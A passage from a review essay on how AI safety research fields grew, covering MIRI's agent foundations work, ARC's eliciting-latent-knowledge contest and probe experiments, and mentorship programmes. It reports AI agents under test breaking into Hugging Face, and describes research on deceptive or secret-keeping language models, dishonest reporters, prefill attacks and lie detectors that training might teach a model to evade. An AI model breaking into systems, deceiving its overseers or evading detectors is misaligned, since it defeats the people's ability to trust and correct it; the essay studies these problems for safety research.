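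MIRI did use the divisions for planning. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) sorted its alignment research into five categories so that Scott Garrabrant could forecast progress in each. Recruitment was harder. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and had required new staff to share its research taste very closely. This would be expected when nobody can write down a newcomer's task in advance, because a supervisor can then judge only whether the newcomer is likely to be confused by the right things.

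Work is much easier to divide once people agree on definitions. Barasz and colleagues specified the programs, the proof system and the game, and ended their paper with a list of open questions, such as what happens with more than two players. Critch could then study programs with limited searches. Twelve years after the FairBot paper, Duclaux and colleagues settled a separate open question about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. They didn't first have to agree with anyone about the nature of agency.

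### Problems that outsiders can take on

Two theoretical programmes have deliberately posed questions of this more separable kind. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from learning theory, an established branch of mathematics about how well a learner can perform with limited data. Its theorems often take a standard form, a limit on how much worse the learner does than the best available strategy, so a newcomer can tell whether an attempted proof has succeeded. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Such an agent considers many sets of probabilities, rather than just one, and prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel thus stated Emmy's problem of being too small to model the world in terms that a specialist in learning theory could work on.

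John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural latents. A latent is something in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The bias explains why a thousand tosses resemble one another, and either half of the tosses is enough to estimate it. Two people with different ways of thinking would therefore both have reason to use the concept. As Levine explains, Wentworth and Lorell found conditions that guarantee that the latents in two models can be translated into each other if the models make the same predictions. A mathematician who knows probability can investigate whether weaker conditions would be enough, even if they have no opinion about AI.

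Both programmes have offered prize money for progress, which requires the organisers to say what they would pay for. Levine has tried to extend this approach to all of theoretical AI safety. Each section of *Math for AI safety* ends with at least one open problem for mathematicians who are new to the subject, often with a small case to try first. One is to find how long a proof two FairBots need to search for before they cooperate, and the suggested first step is to make a table of results for simple programs. Levine also used AI models to produce about 200 pages of candidate problems in one night and to check which were well posed.

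A shortage of separate problems therefore no longer obviously limits how many people can work on agent foundations, but it is still uncertain whether the answers will combine into anything useful. Interpretability has the same difficulty, but explaining one attention head at least explains part of a real model, whereas solving a problem based on the wrong definition may explain nothing about any AI.

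### MIRI's changes of direction

Agent foundations depended on one institute, MIRI, for most of its history, so MIRI's decisions are hard to separate from the difficulties of the subject. MIRI published its agenda in 2014 and released its early results openly. MIRI (2017) announced in a fundraising update that it would explore new research directions while continuing with the agenda.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the new directions in the 2018 update. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, that would produce systems people could understand from the start. The researchers would test their intuitions by writing software and improving it quickly. Soares reported that engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute and that MIRI no longer needed such a close match in research taste. In effect, MIRI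 was trying to get faster feedback on its ideas and make its work easier to divide.

At the same time, MIRI made its research much harder for outsiders to evaluate. Under its new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results stayed private unless somebody decided to release them. MIRI already worried about the effects of publication. According to Anna Salamon, a board member, it had tried to make sure that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. Soares also mentioned spending little time writing papers, and acknowledged that outsiders would probably see no practical interest in the new work. Even inside MIRI, people had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Running software had given them more to test, but the tests did not show whether they were closer to aligned AI.

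MIRI hoped to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, and in late 2018 it reported a net gain of two so far. Two years later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and MIRI's leaders thought advanced AI might arrive before it could help.

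The programme MIRI began in 2017 failed in 2020, but its 2014 agenda did not. MIRI was still publishing theory that year, including infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. In 2024, however, MIRI moved its main effort to communications and policy and closed its agent foundations team.

### The subject or the institution

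Lack of money does not explain the failure in 2020. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million that year, had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, and decided it did not need a formal fundraiser. The institute could afford to employ people, but they still had no reliable way to tell whether the research was working.

Secrecy better explains part of the stall. Students cannot extend unpublished results, and hiring committees cannot assess them. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the leaders' reports to judge the programme, and they had little evidence for disagreeing when those leaders lost hope in 2020. A university department that pursued the same ideas in public might have failed too, but it would have left papers, graduates and a clearer record of what went wrong.

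But secrecy cannot explain everything, because agent foundations did not become a large field even when MIRI published openly. Kosoy and Wentworth have since worked largely in public, on problems that are easier to divide among researchers, and their programmes remain small. Agent foundations probably had trouble recruiting regardless of secrecy, and secrecy made this worse just as interpretability researchers were releasing tools that anyone could use.

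MIRI's decision to look for an alternative to gradient descent made sense if neural networks were too opaque to align. But it also cut the researchers off from the systems that almost everybody else in AI was studying, and so from most possible colleagues and many possible tests. A theoretical programme could have made the opposite choice. The evidence therefore suggests that much of the isolation came from MIRI's own choices, while the difficulty of checking definitions came mainly from the subject. One institute's record cannot show how much the subject would have grown without that isolation.

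### Whether a compact theory of agency exists

Agent foundations might also have stalled because there is no compact theory of agency to find. Its supporters reply that hardly anyone has looked. At most a few dozen people have worked on it full time, while enormous effort has gone into improving neural networks. Soares points out that Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to explain electricity and magnetism, and that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same ideas in a few equations, which let others learn them and build on them much faster. Before Maxwell, the subject might have seemed too messy for such a theory. If so, the present confusion about agency is weak evidence that the confusion will last.

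This argument has the same weakness as the case for copying cryptography, which is that people remember the subjects that turned out to be simple. Many other subjects, such as the history of a language or the anatomy of a particular animal, have regularities but no short set of equations.

There is already one compact theory of agency. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if they were maximising the average value of some numerical score. One condition, for example, is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Economists have used the theory ever since, but it assumes that agents can do unlimited calculation, which real minds cannot. Sceptics think a theory without this assumption would lose most of its simplicity, because a limited mind relies on a collection of shortcuts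 that depend on its history and construction. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, with its backup heads and unexplained interactions, looks more like such a collection than like something a compact theory could describe.

Recent AI progress also supports the sceptics in one respect, because engineers made AI systems far more capable as agents without agreeing on what an agent is. Levine cites estimates that the software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from ones that would take a skilled person seconds in 2019 to ones that would take about sixteen hours by May 2026. This shows that people can build such systems without a compact theory, though not that they can make them safe without one. Demski and Garrabrant had already noted that evolution produced human brains without any understanding of these problems.

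Recent theorems give supporters of agent foundations some encouragement. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment must behave as if it had an accurate model of cause and effect. Levine illustrates how to recover that model with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment X can work only when a hidden condition is present, and treatment Y only when it is absent. An experimenter raises the probability of the condition and sees the agent switch from Y to X at 25%. The two treatments must look equally good to the agent at that point, so 0.25 × (X's success rate) = 0.75 × (Y's success rate), which means the agent is acting as if X were three times as effective as Y. By repeating this test for other choices, the experimenter can reconstruct the agent's whole model of what affects its score.

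In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. The agent's choices are enough to work out how it expects the world to respond to its actions. The upper bound on the error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, halving when the number of steps quadruples. These theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, however it is built, and agent foundations researchers have long sought results this general.

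They leave out much of what matters for safety. The treatment example works only because the experimenter already knows what the agent is trying to achieve. If both its beliefs and its goals are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Levine also notes that the Richens and Everitt theorem does not establish how, or even whether, a neural network represents the model internally. So there may be a compact theory of what capable agents must know without an equally compact one of what a particular agent wants.

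Events in 2026 showed that theory was still far from predicting how real agents behave. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, even though this seemed to be against their own interests. Open-source game theory offers one way to think about such cooperation, but these agents were language models, not programs searching for proofs about each other's code. Much simpler cases are also unsolved. Levine describes a game in which the coin an AI should collect is always at the right-hand end during training, so the AI may learn to go to the coin or merely to go right. In September 2026, Levine wrote that calculating the chance that a small neural network learns the wrong rule was an open problem, even for a network with only two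 neurons in its hidden layer.

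## Eliciting latent knowledge as a prize contest and as an experiment

Like agent foundations, ELK began as a theoretical problem that people worked on without running models. But within a year of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) report, other researchers were looking for hidden knowledge in real language models. ELK's history therefore allows a rough comparison between work on similar questions with and without experiments.

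### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagined a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owner to control. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the current camera footage to predict what the camera would show next if the AI took a given sequence of actions. The AI considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

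A problem arises if some sequence leads to good footage even though the diamond is missing. A thief might put a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must model what the thief would do, so the information is somewhere inside the AI. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer.

Christiano and colleagues therefore added a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it only on cases they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal calculations into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports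 that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer a human judge would reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If a case like the one in the last row got into the training data, training would penalize the honest reporter. Even without such mistakes, the honest reporter fits the data no better than the human simulator does. Training may also find the human simulator more easily, because the predictor might represent the world in terms that have no simple relation to "diamond" or "thief". Translating its knowledge would then take more calculation than guessing what a person would think.

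### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which this training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder must then either show that the situation is inconsistent or that the training would still work, or propose something new.

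In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool people watching the footage. The operator, who knows what happened, then supplies the correct answers for training. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observers think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitated the observers would get the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator would get it right.

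The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's answers as well as the direct translator does. But a more capable AI might later find an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that nobody knows. Even the thorough observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would say the diamond was safe.

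A counterexample counted only if the AI understood the question and gave a plainly wrong answer even though it knew the right one. Christiano and colleagues usually assumed that both the AI and the people reasoned with a Bayes net, a diagram of how facts make other facts more or less likely. They expected real AI systems to be much messier, but saw no reason to trust a method in a complicated case if it failed in this simple one.

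### Quick feedback, but only on failure

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, thought this method addressed a serious weakness of alignment theory. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), he worried that theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress" because they have no natural way to find out whether an insight matters. In ARC's game, researchers could reject an idea once they imagined a single case where it failed. They could therefore propose and discard ideas every day, about as fast as an interpretability researcher can test ideas about attention heads.

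But the game gave almost no information about partial success. A strategy counted as a failure whether it would fail for one conceivable AI in a thousand or for nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues could give their circuit a percentage score for others to beat, but nobody could say that a new ELK proposal was 3% better than the last one. ARC did learn from each round, since every new proposal had to deal with all the earlier counterexamples, but the growing list didn't show how far away a solution was.

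ARC had good reasons to insist on the worst case. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on today's AI might stop working soon after AI systems surpass people, leaving too little time to invent another. They also hoped the worst-case problem would be easier to work on, because people can analyse a simple imaginary example faster than they can run an experiment. The worst-case standard mainly hurt newcomers, who could have twenty ideas rejected without learning whether they were improving.

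### The 2022 prize

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals for ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample listed so far, even if the judges then thought of a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that was especially promising or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants could therefore win without solving ELK if they made the breaker think of something new, which the game itself did not count as even a partial success.

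ARC wrote that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Karnofsky said more bluntly that it existed mostly to find potential recruits for ARC, whose staff then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC had money and an open problem but hardly any people, so the contest was a small attempt to engineer a critical mass.

The contest drew a large response. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 (about $7,800 on average) and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counts only 30 proposals by mid-January, so most arrived in the last month. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in the four rounds of an earlier contest, whose organisers blamed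 its decline partly on a lack of prestige.

Nobody won the $50,000. One of the largest awards, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts where the thief puts up the screen a little faster each time, the screen eventually goes up between two frames of the footage. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the last two thefts are nearly identical, while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

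ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. This similarity is some of the best evidence that ELK was hard to divide into smaller problems. The entrants all attempted the whole problem from the same starting point, and many arrived at the same few ideas, whereas nearly two hundred proposals to explain circuits in language models could each have covered a different behaviour.

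The work was also hard for outsiders to judge. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Unlike someone attacking a cipher, a breaker in ARC's game only had to describe an AI that might exist, and a few people at ARC judged whether the description was coherent and new. A university hiring committee would have had trouble telling what a prize from them meant.

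The contest did not directly increase mentorship capacity. ARC offered to answer questions and comment briefly on outlines, but warned that it might run out of time if many people entered. Its two researchers would each have had almost a hundred of the 197 proposals to read. In the toy model of growth, the contest is like multiplying applicants without adding mentors or jobs. A contest can help a small organisation choose whom to hire, but it can't train the people who aren't hired.

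### What the winners did next

Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, is the clearest example of what Karnofsky had hoped for. Christiano's *returning to arc* (2026) names Hilton as ARC's vice-president of research, though he might have joined ARC without the contest.

Several other winners later published experiments on related subjects. Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent true and false statements. Oam Patel worked on making a model more truthful by changing its internal activity as it runs. Nate Thomas helped create tests for detecting tampered measurements, a version of the diamond problem that researchers can run on a computer. Vikrant Varma co-wrote a critique of the best-known experimental method. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer worked on an Anthropic study in which researchers deliberately trained models to be deceptive.

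These seven people are not a representative sample, because experimental papers are easier to trace than theoretical work that stayed in private notes or on forums. Some winners were already involved in alignment, such as Carl Shulman, whose comments ARC's report acknowledges. The contest clearly reached capable people who kept working on honesty and deception, but the careers that are easiest to trace mostly led to experimental work.

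### Searching for truth inside a model

In December 2022, ten months after the contest closed, Burns, Ye and colleagues published the best-known of the early experiments in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their worry was much the same as ARC's, that a model trained to please human judges may learn to make errors the judges cannot detect. They ignored the model's answers and looked for signs of truth in its internal activity.

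Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activity each time. They subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions and for all the "No" versions, so that the difference between the two words themselves largely disappears. A linear probe then turns each record into a probability that the statement is true. If these probabilities are *p* for the "Yes" version and *q* for the "No" version, training adjusts the probe to minimise

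loss = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything.

| p ("Yes" is true) | q ("No" is true) | Before the plus sign | After the plus sign | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
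| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Training the probe requires no correct answers, so in principle the method could work on questions that no human can answer. But the probe only sorts the questions into two groups, and somebody still has to decide which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling matched the correct answers better.

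Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the same data, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes that learned from the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That is the result someone hoping to solve ELK would want, but the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that a model keeps its knowledge when it gives false answers came mainly from UnifiedQA.

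### What else the probe could find

Contrast-consistent search relied on the idea that few things inside a model behave like truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score on the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. For example, a probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 for every other question. Both parts of the loss would then be zero.

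The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training would find them. They gave DeepMind's Chinchilla model a set of film reviews and looked for probes that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly.

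In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This was an extreme test, because the prompts also said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied. With a model trained to follow instructions, the wording had to be even more emphatic to get the same result. A simpler statistical method made similar predictions without using the loss from contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the search had mostly been finding whatever feature stood out most.

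Like the human simulator, the probe in the Alice experiment reported what somebody believed instead of what was true. ARC's thought experiment had described this kind of failure two years earlier, and Varma had worked on a winning entry in ARC's contest, so conceptual research had been useful to experimenters. The experiment also showed the failure in an existing model, which the game between builder and breaker could not do. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods without labelled answers to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) soon tried to repair the method by reducing the influence of such distracting features.

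### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, the mistake was to accept an answer only if its first digit was one too high.

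Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates a future where people can check only simple answers from a truthful AI but need to know when it is wrong about difficult ones. They measured the chance that a probe would score a random true statement above a random false one. They compared this with a floor, set by a probe that learned Bob's mistakes, and a ceiling, set by a probe that learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts. As in activation patching, they calculated how much of the gap between floor and ceiling the method closed.

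The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's false output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained the way its inventors intended, on all the questions at once.

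This is close to the simplest strategy in ARC's report, training the reporter on easy questions and hoping that it would be honest about hard ones. ARC had rejected that strategy after one counterexample, but Mallen and colleagues found that a version of it worked fairly well. The two results don't conflict, because ARC asked whether the strategy could ever fail. Mallen and colleagues measured how often it did, which gave later researchers a number to improve that ARC's counterexample had not provided.

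### Models that keep secrets

By 2025 researchers had begun training language models to hide things. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training text. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity with interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. The team included Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had also worked on activation patching.

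*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this to three families of models. Models in one family, for example, replied as if they knew that the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective in every setting was a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Interpretability tools also helped consistently, but less. The project released its models and code as a public benchmark so that other groups could compare their methods on the same secrets.

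*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas earlier projects trained a separate program to interpret the model's internal activity.

### An easier problem

None of these experiments tests ELK as ARC posed it.

| Work | What the model knows | How researchers check the answer | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Facts that people cannot discover or check | By argument | An honest reporter in every case anyone can imagine |
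| Burns and colleagues | Answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions | Against published answers | Higher average accuracy |
| Mallen and colleagues | Correct answers behind a trained mistake | Against known answers | A larger share of the gap recovered |
| *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* | A fact it has learned to conceal | The researchers chose the secret | More correct guesses by an auditor |

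The difference is partly unavoidable because, as Mallen and colleagues explain, nobody would know whether a probe had found the truth if human experts could not answer the questions. Researchers therefore use questions they can answer and pretend that they can't. This is a reasonable substitute for difficult questions, but not for the case that worried ARC most, in which the AI describes the world using concepts that people do not have. For example, researchers who plant a secret word in a model already have a name for what they are looking for.

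The experiments also mostly test whether outsiders can extract information from a finished model, whereas ARC wanted a way to train an honest one. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer by studying what happens when developers use a lie detector during training. The model might become honest or might learn to evade the detector. FAR.AI found that training reduced deception under certain conditions, including a detector that caught a high proportion of lies and a strong penalty for moving too far from the original model. This result is useful to developers, but it would not satisfy ARC's rule, because the breaker could choose other conditions.

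*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since clarified why the original problem is so hard. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest AI. The paper describes an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. If the developers have no measurements of sunshine, they can reward only answers that pass their evaluation. An AI that gives its honest opinion and one that works out which answer would pass may then earn identical rewards, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

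The theorem does not rule out strategies that examine a model's internals, or ones that usually work but carry no guarantee. ARC's 2022 contest rules had already advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box". Friedl and colleagues turned this suspicion into a theorem whose proof outsiders can check. They also remark that the field had lacked a precise framework for saying what ELK research should aim for. Such a framework might have made the contest easier to judge and its entries easier to build on.

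### Whether ELK failed or was absorbed

ARC's game of proposals and counterexamples did not become a field, but the question behind it spread widely, and the meaning of "eliciting latent knowledge" changed as it spread. ARC had defined the term as a search for a training strategy. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), an interpretability paper about a model that recognises events in videos, describes eliciting latent knowledge as a field that looks for patterns in a model's activity that reliably track the truth, and cites Burns and colleagues for this. Nardo's Alignment Forum post *Detecting deception* (2025) lists it as one of several uses for deception detectors.

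Lie detection now looks like an established research topic. A 2025 review of the safety field has an entry for it, *Lie and deception detectors*, and *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports on a meeting where Nanda spoke. Smith and Chughtai (2025) observe that people often cite detecting strategic deception as a main reason for interpretability research. A sufficiently capable deceiver would behave almost exactly like an honest model, so interpretability may be the only way to catch it.

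This version attracted more people because a student can choose a public model, a set of questions and a type of probe, and get a score that a reviewer will understand. Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of probe on their quirky models, and anyone with a new kind could add it to the comparison. Experiments gave researchers the measure of partial success that ARC's game lacked, and made the work easier to divide and judge.

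But ELK's history doesn't prove that experiments caused the growth. Burns and colleagues published just as language models were becoming popular, and interest in whether chatbots lie would have increased even if ARC had never written its report. Interpretability also already had tools and researchers who could take up the question. ARC remained small. Its next paper was about an open problem that ARC then considered central to its approach to ELK, and ARC later adopted the broader goal of explaining how neural networks behave.

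ARC's arguments still apply to new experimental methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Contest entrants suggested something similar in 2022, and ARC objected that a model might learn what each grade of evaluator tends to say without learning to tell the truth. Its answers for a grade that never appeared in training could then be wrong. Researchers can test for this by leaving their best human evaluators out of training and checking the model's answers against theirs, but they have no ideal evaluator to check against.

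## Mentors, training programmes and academic acceptance

ARC's contest found capable people but could not train them. People who became curious about interpretability could get a supervisor, a project and a stipend from any of several programmes. These programmes have published enough figures to show roughly how the field produces researchers.

### Training in interpretability

The largest programme is MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers to AI safety spend about twelve weeks on research under a mentor. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026. MATS now has 631 alumni, and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In the 2026 conference dataset, it has primary credit for 48 safety papers, the most of any organisation, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind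 with 42. The counting rules favoured MATS, because a fellowship got primary credit even if it was only thanked in a paper, while a company had to lead the work. Google DeepMind therefore got primary credit for only 42 papers, though its staff appear on 107.

MATS covers the whole of AI safety, and its *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* identifies eight interpretability streams for summer 2026, each led by one or more mentors. These streams drew 604 applicants, of whom the mentors listed 41 as people they wanted. Mathematical ability predicted their choices better than any other quality MATS scored, but it made almost no difference to mentors who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Interpretability mentors therefore compete for some of the mathematically able people whom agent foundations researchers would most like to recruit.

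Those eight streams don't include Neel Nanda's, which has its own admissions process. Applicants spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send in what they found. In the round that began in September 2025, Nanda planned to take about 32 of them for five weeks online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would then continue in person for twelve weeks. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so supervising eight people takes six hours of meetings. In an earlier group, five of the eight had done hardly any interpretability before.

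Nanda's fellows take between six and eighteen months from the start of the online phase to finish a first paper, because many need an extension of three to twelve months. Almost all recent fellows have published at a leading machine learning conference. By 2025 Nanda had supervised about 50 people. Seven of them were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were leading teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He has now supervised about 60 people, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

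Some of these people now train others. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the indirect object study and later became one of Nanda's fellows, is now a MATS mentor. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda has no room for, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Joseph Bloom, another former fellow, heads a team at the AI Security Institute and has supervised a paper at a different training programme, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

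Figures for MATS as a whole are less impressive but cover more people. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and broke down 106 replies by cohort. About 64% of these respondents had published something since the fellowship, and a third had a paper at a leading conference. Only 12 of the 33 from the latest two cohorts had published, compared with 56 of the other 73, which again suggests that a first paper often takes more than a few months. MATS warns that successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

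Beginners can learn the basics at ARENA, a five-week course in London. One week covers interpretability, including the indirect object circuit. In the summer 2026 course, students' average confidence in their ability to identify circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10. ARENA received 571 applications for that course, and 27 people started and 26 finished. Six of them had full-time safety jobs waiting, but all six had secured those jobs before the course began.

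### Training in conceptual research

MIRI trained people in agent foundations through research workshops and a summer fellows programme. Comparable data are missing for both on how many people applied and took part, who supervised them, and how many were still doing this kind of research a few years later. The workshop that led to the FairBot theorem shows that the format could produce good work. It is much harder to assess how well the format produced researchers, and the closest evidence is MIRI's small net gain in researchers by late 2018. Figures are also missing for the fellowship at Dovetail Research, the largest active agent foundations group.

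PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from other disciplines with alignment mentors for three months. Two of its twelve fellows in 2024 had projects close to agent foundations. Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of cause and effect at different levels of abstraction, and Mateusz Bagiński worked on the concepts people use to describe minds and agency. Baram Sosis tried to measure what language models believe while they reason, which is closer to ELK.

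Other fellows ended up in or near interpretability. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied which sparse autoencoder features tend to occur together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on statistical theory that some interpretability researchers use, and may go on to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS noticed that its 2024 projects dealt more with present-day machine learning than its 2023 projects had. So although PIBBSS set out to bring in unusual perspectives, it was also training people for interpretability, the field that already had the most jobs.

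Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, is expanding fastest. It began with a conference in the summer of 2024, which was planned for more than a hundred people and included agent foundations among its topics. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at its third conference, in August 2026.

In April 2026 Iliad started the Iliad Intensive, a four-week course similar to ARENA but with more mathematics and less coding. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants. The course had a day each on agent foundations, ideal agents, and abstractions and latents, and also one on mechanistic interpretability. About 15 researchers wrote the materials, almost one per student, although later courses can reuse them. Iliad announced five more Intensives for 2026 and later added three fellowship cohorts to the one already due to start in September, citing the number and quality of its applicants. Figures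 for those later rounds are missing.

ARC has grown more by hiring than by teaching, though only from two researchers to about four. Figures for how many people applied, received offers or left are missing. ARC also took part in MATS in 2026, as one of the groups that fellows could join (*Summer 2026*).

| Programme | Round | Applicants | Places | Mentors or teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, all subjects | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | About 100 |
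| Nanda's stream | From September 2025 | Missing | About 32, then about 8 | 1 |
| ARENA | May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 | 4 teaching assistants |
| PIBBSS | Summer 2024 | Missing | 12 | At least 9 |
| Iliad Intensive | April 2026 | 40 | 16 | About 15 wrote materials |
| MIRI summer fellows | All | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Dovetail fellowship | All | Missing | Missing | Missing |

ARENA accepted about one applicant in twenty, and the Iliad Intensive accepted two in five. Someone who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves some further mathematics asked whether that was enough, and was told they would probably have got into the April course. The Intensive may have accepted a larger share because few people wanted to study theory, but it was also new and had advertised only briefly.

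### Why one mentor can supervise more interpretability students

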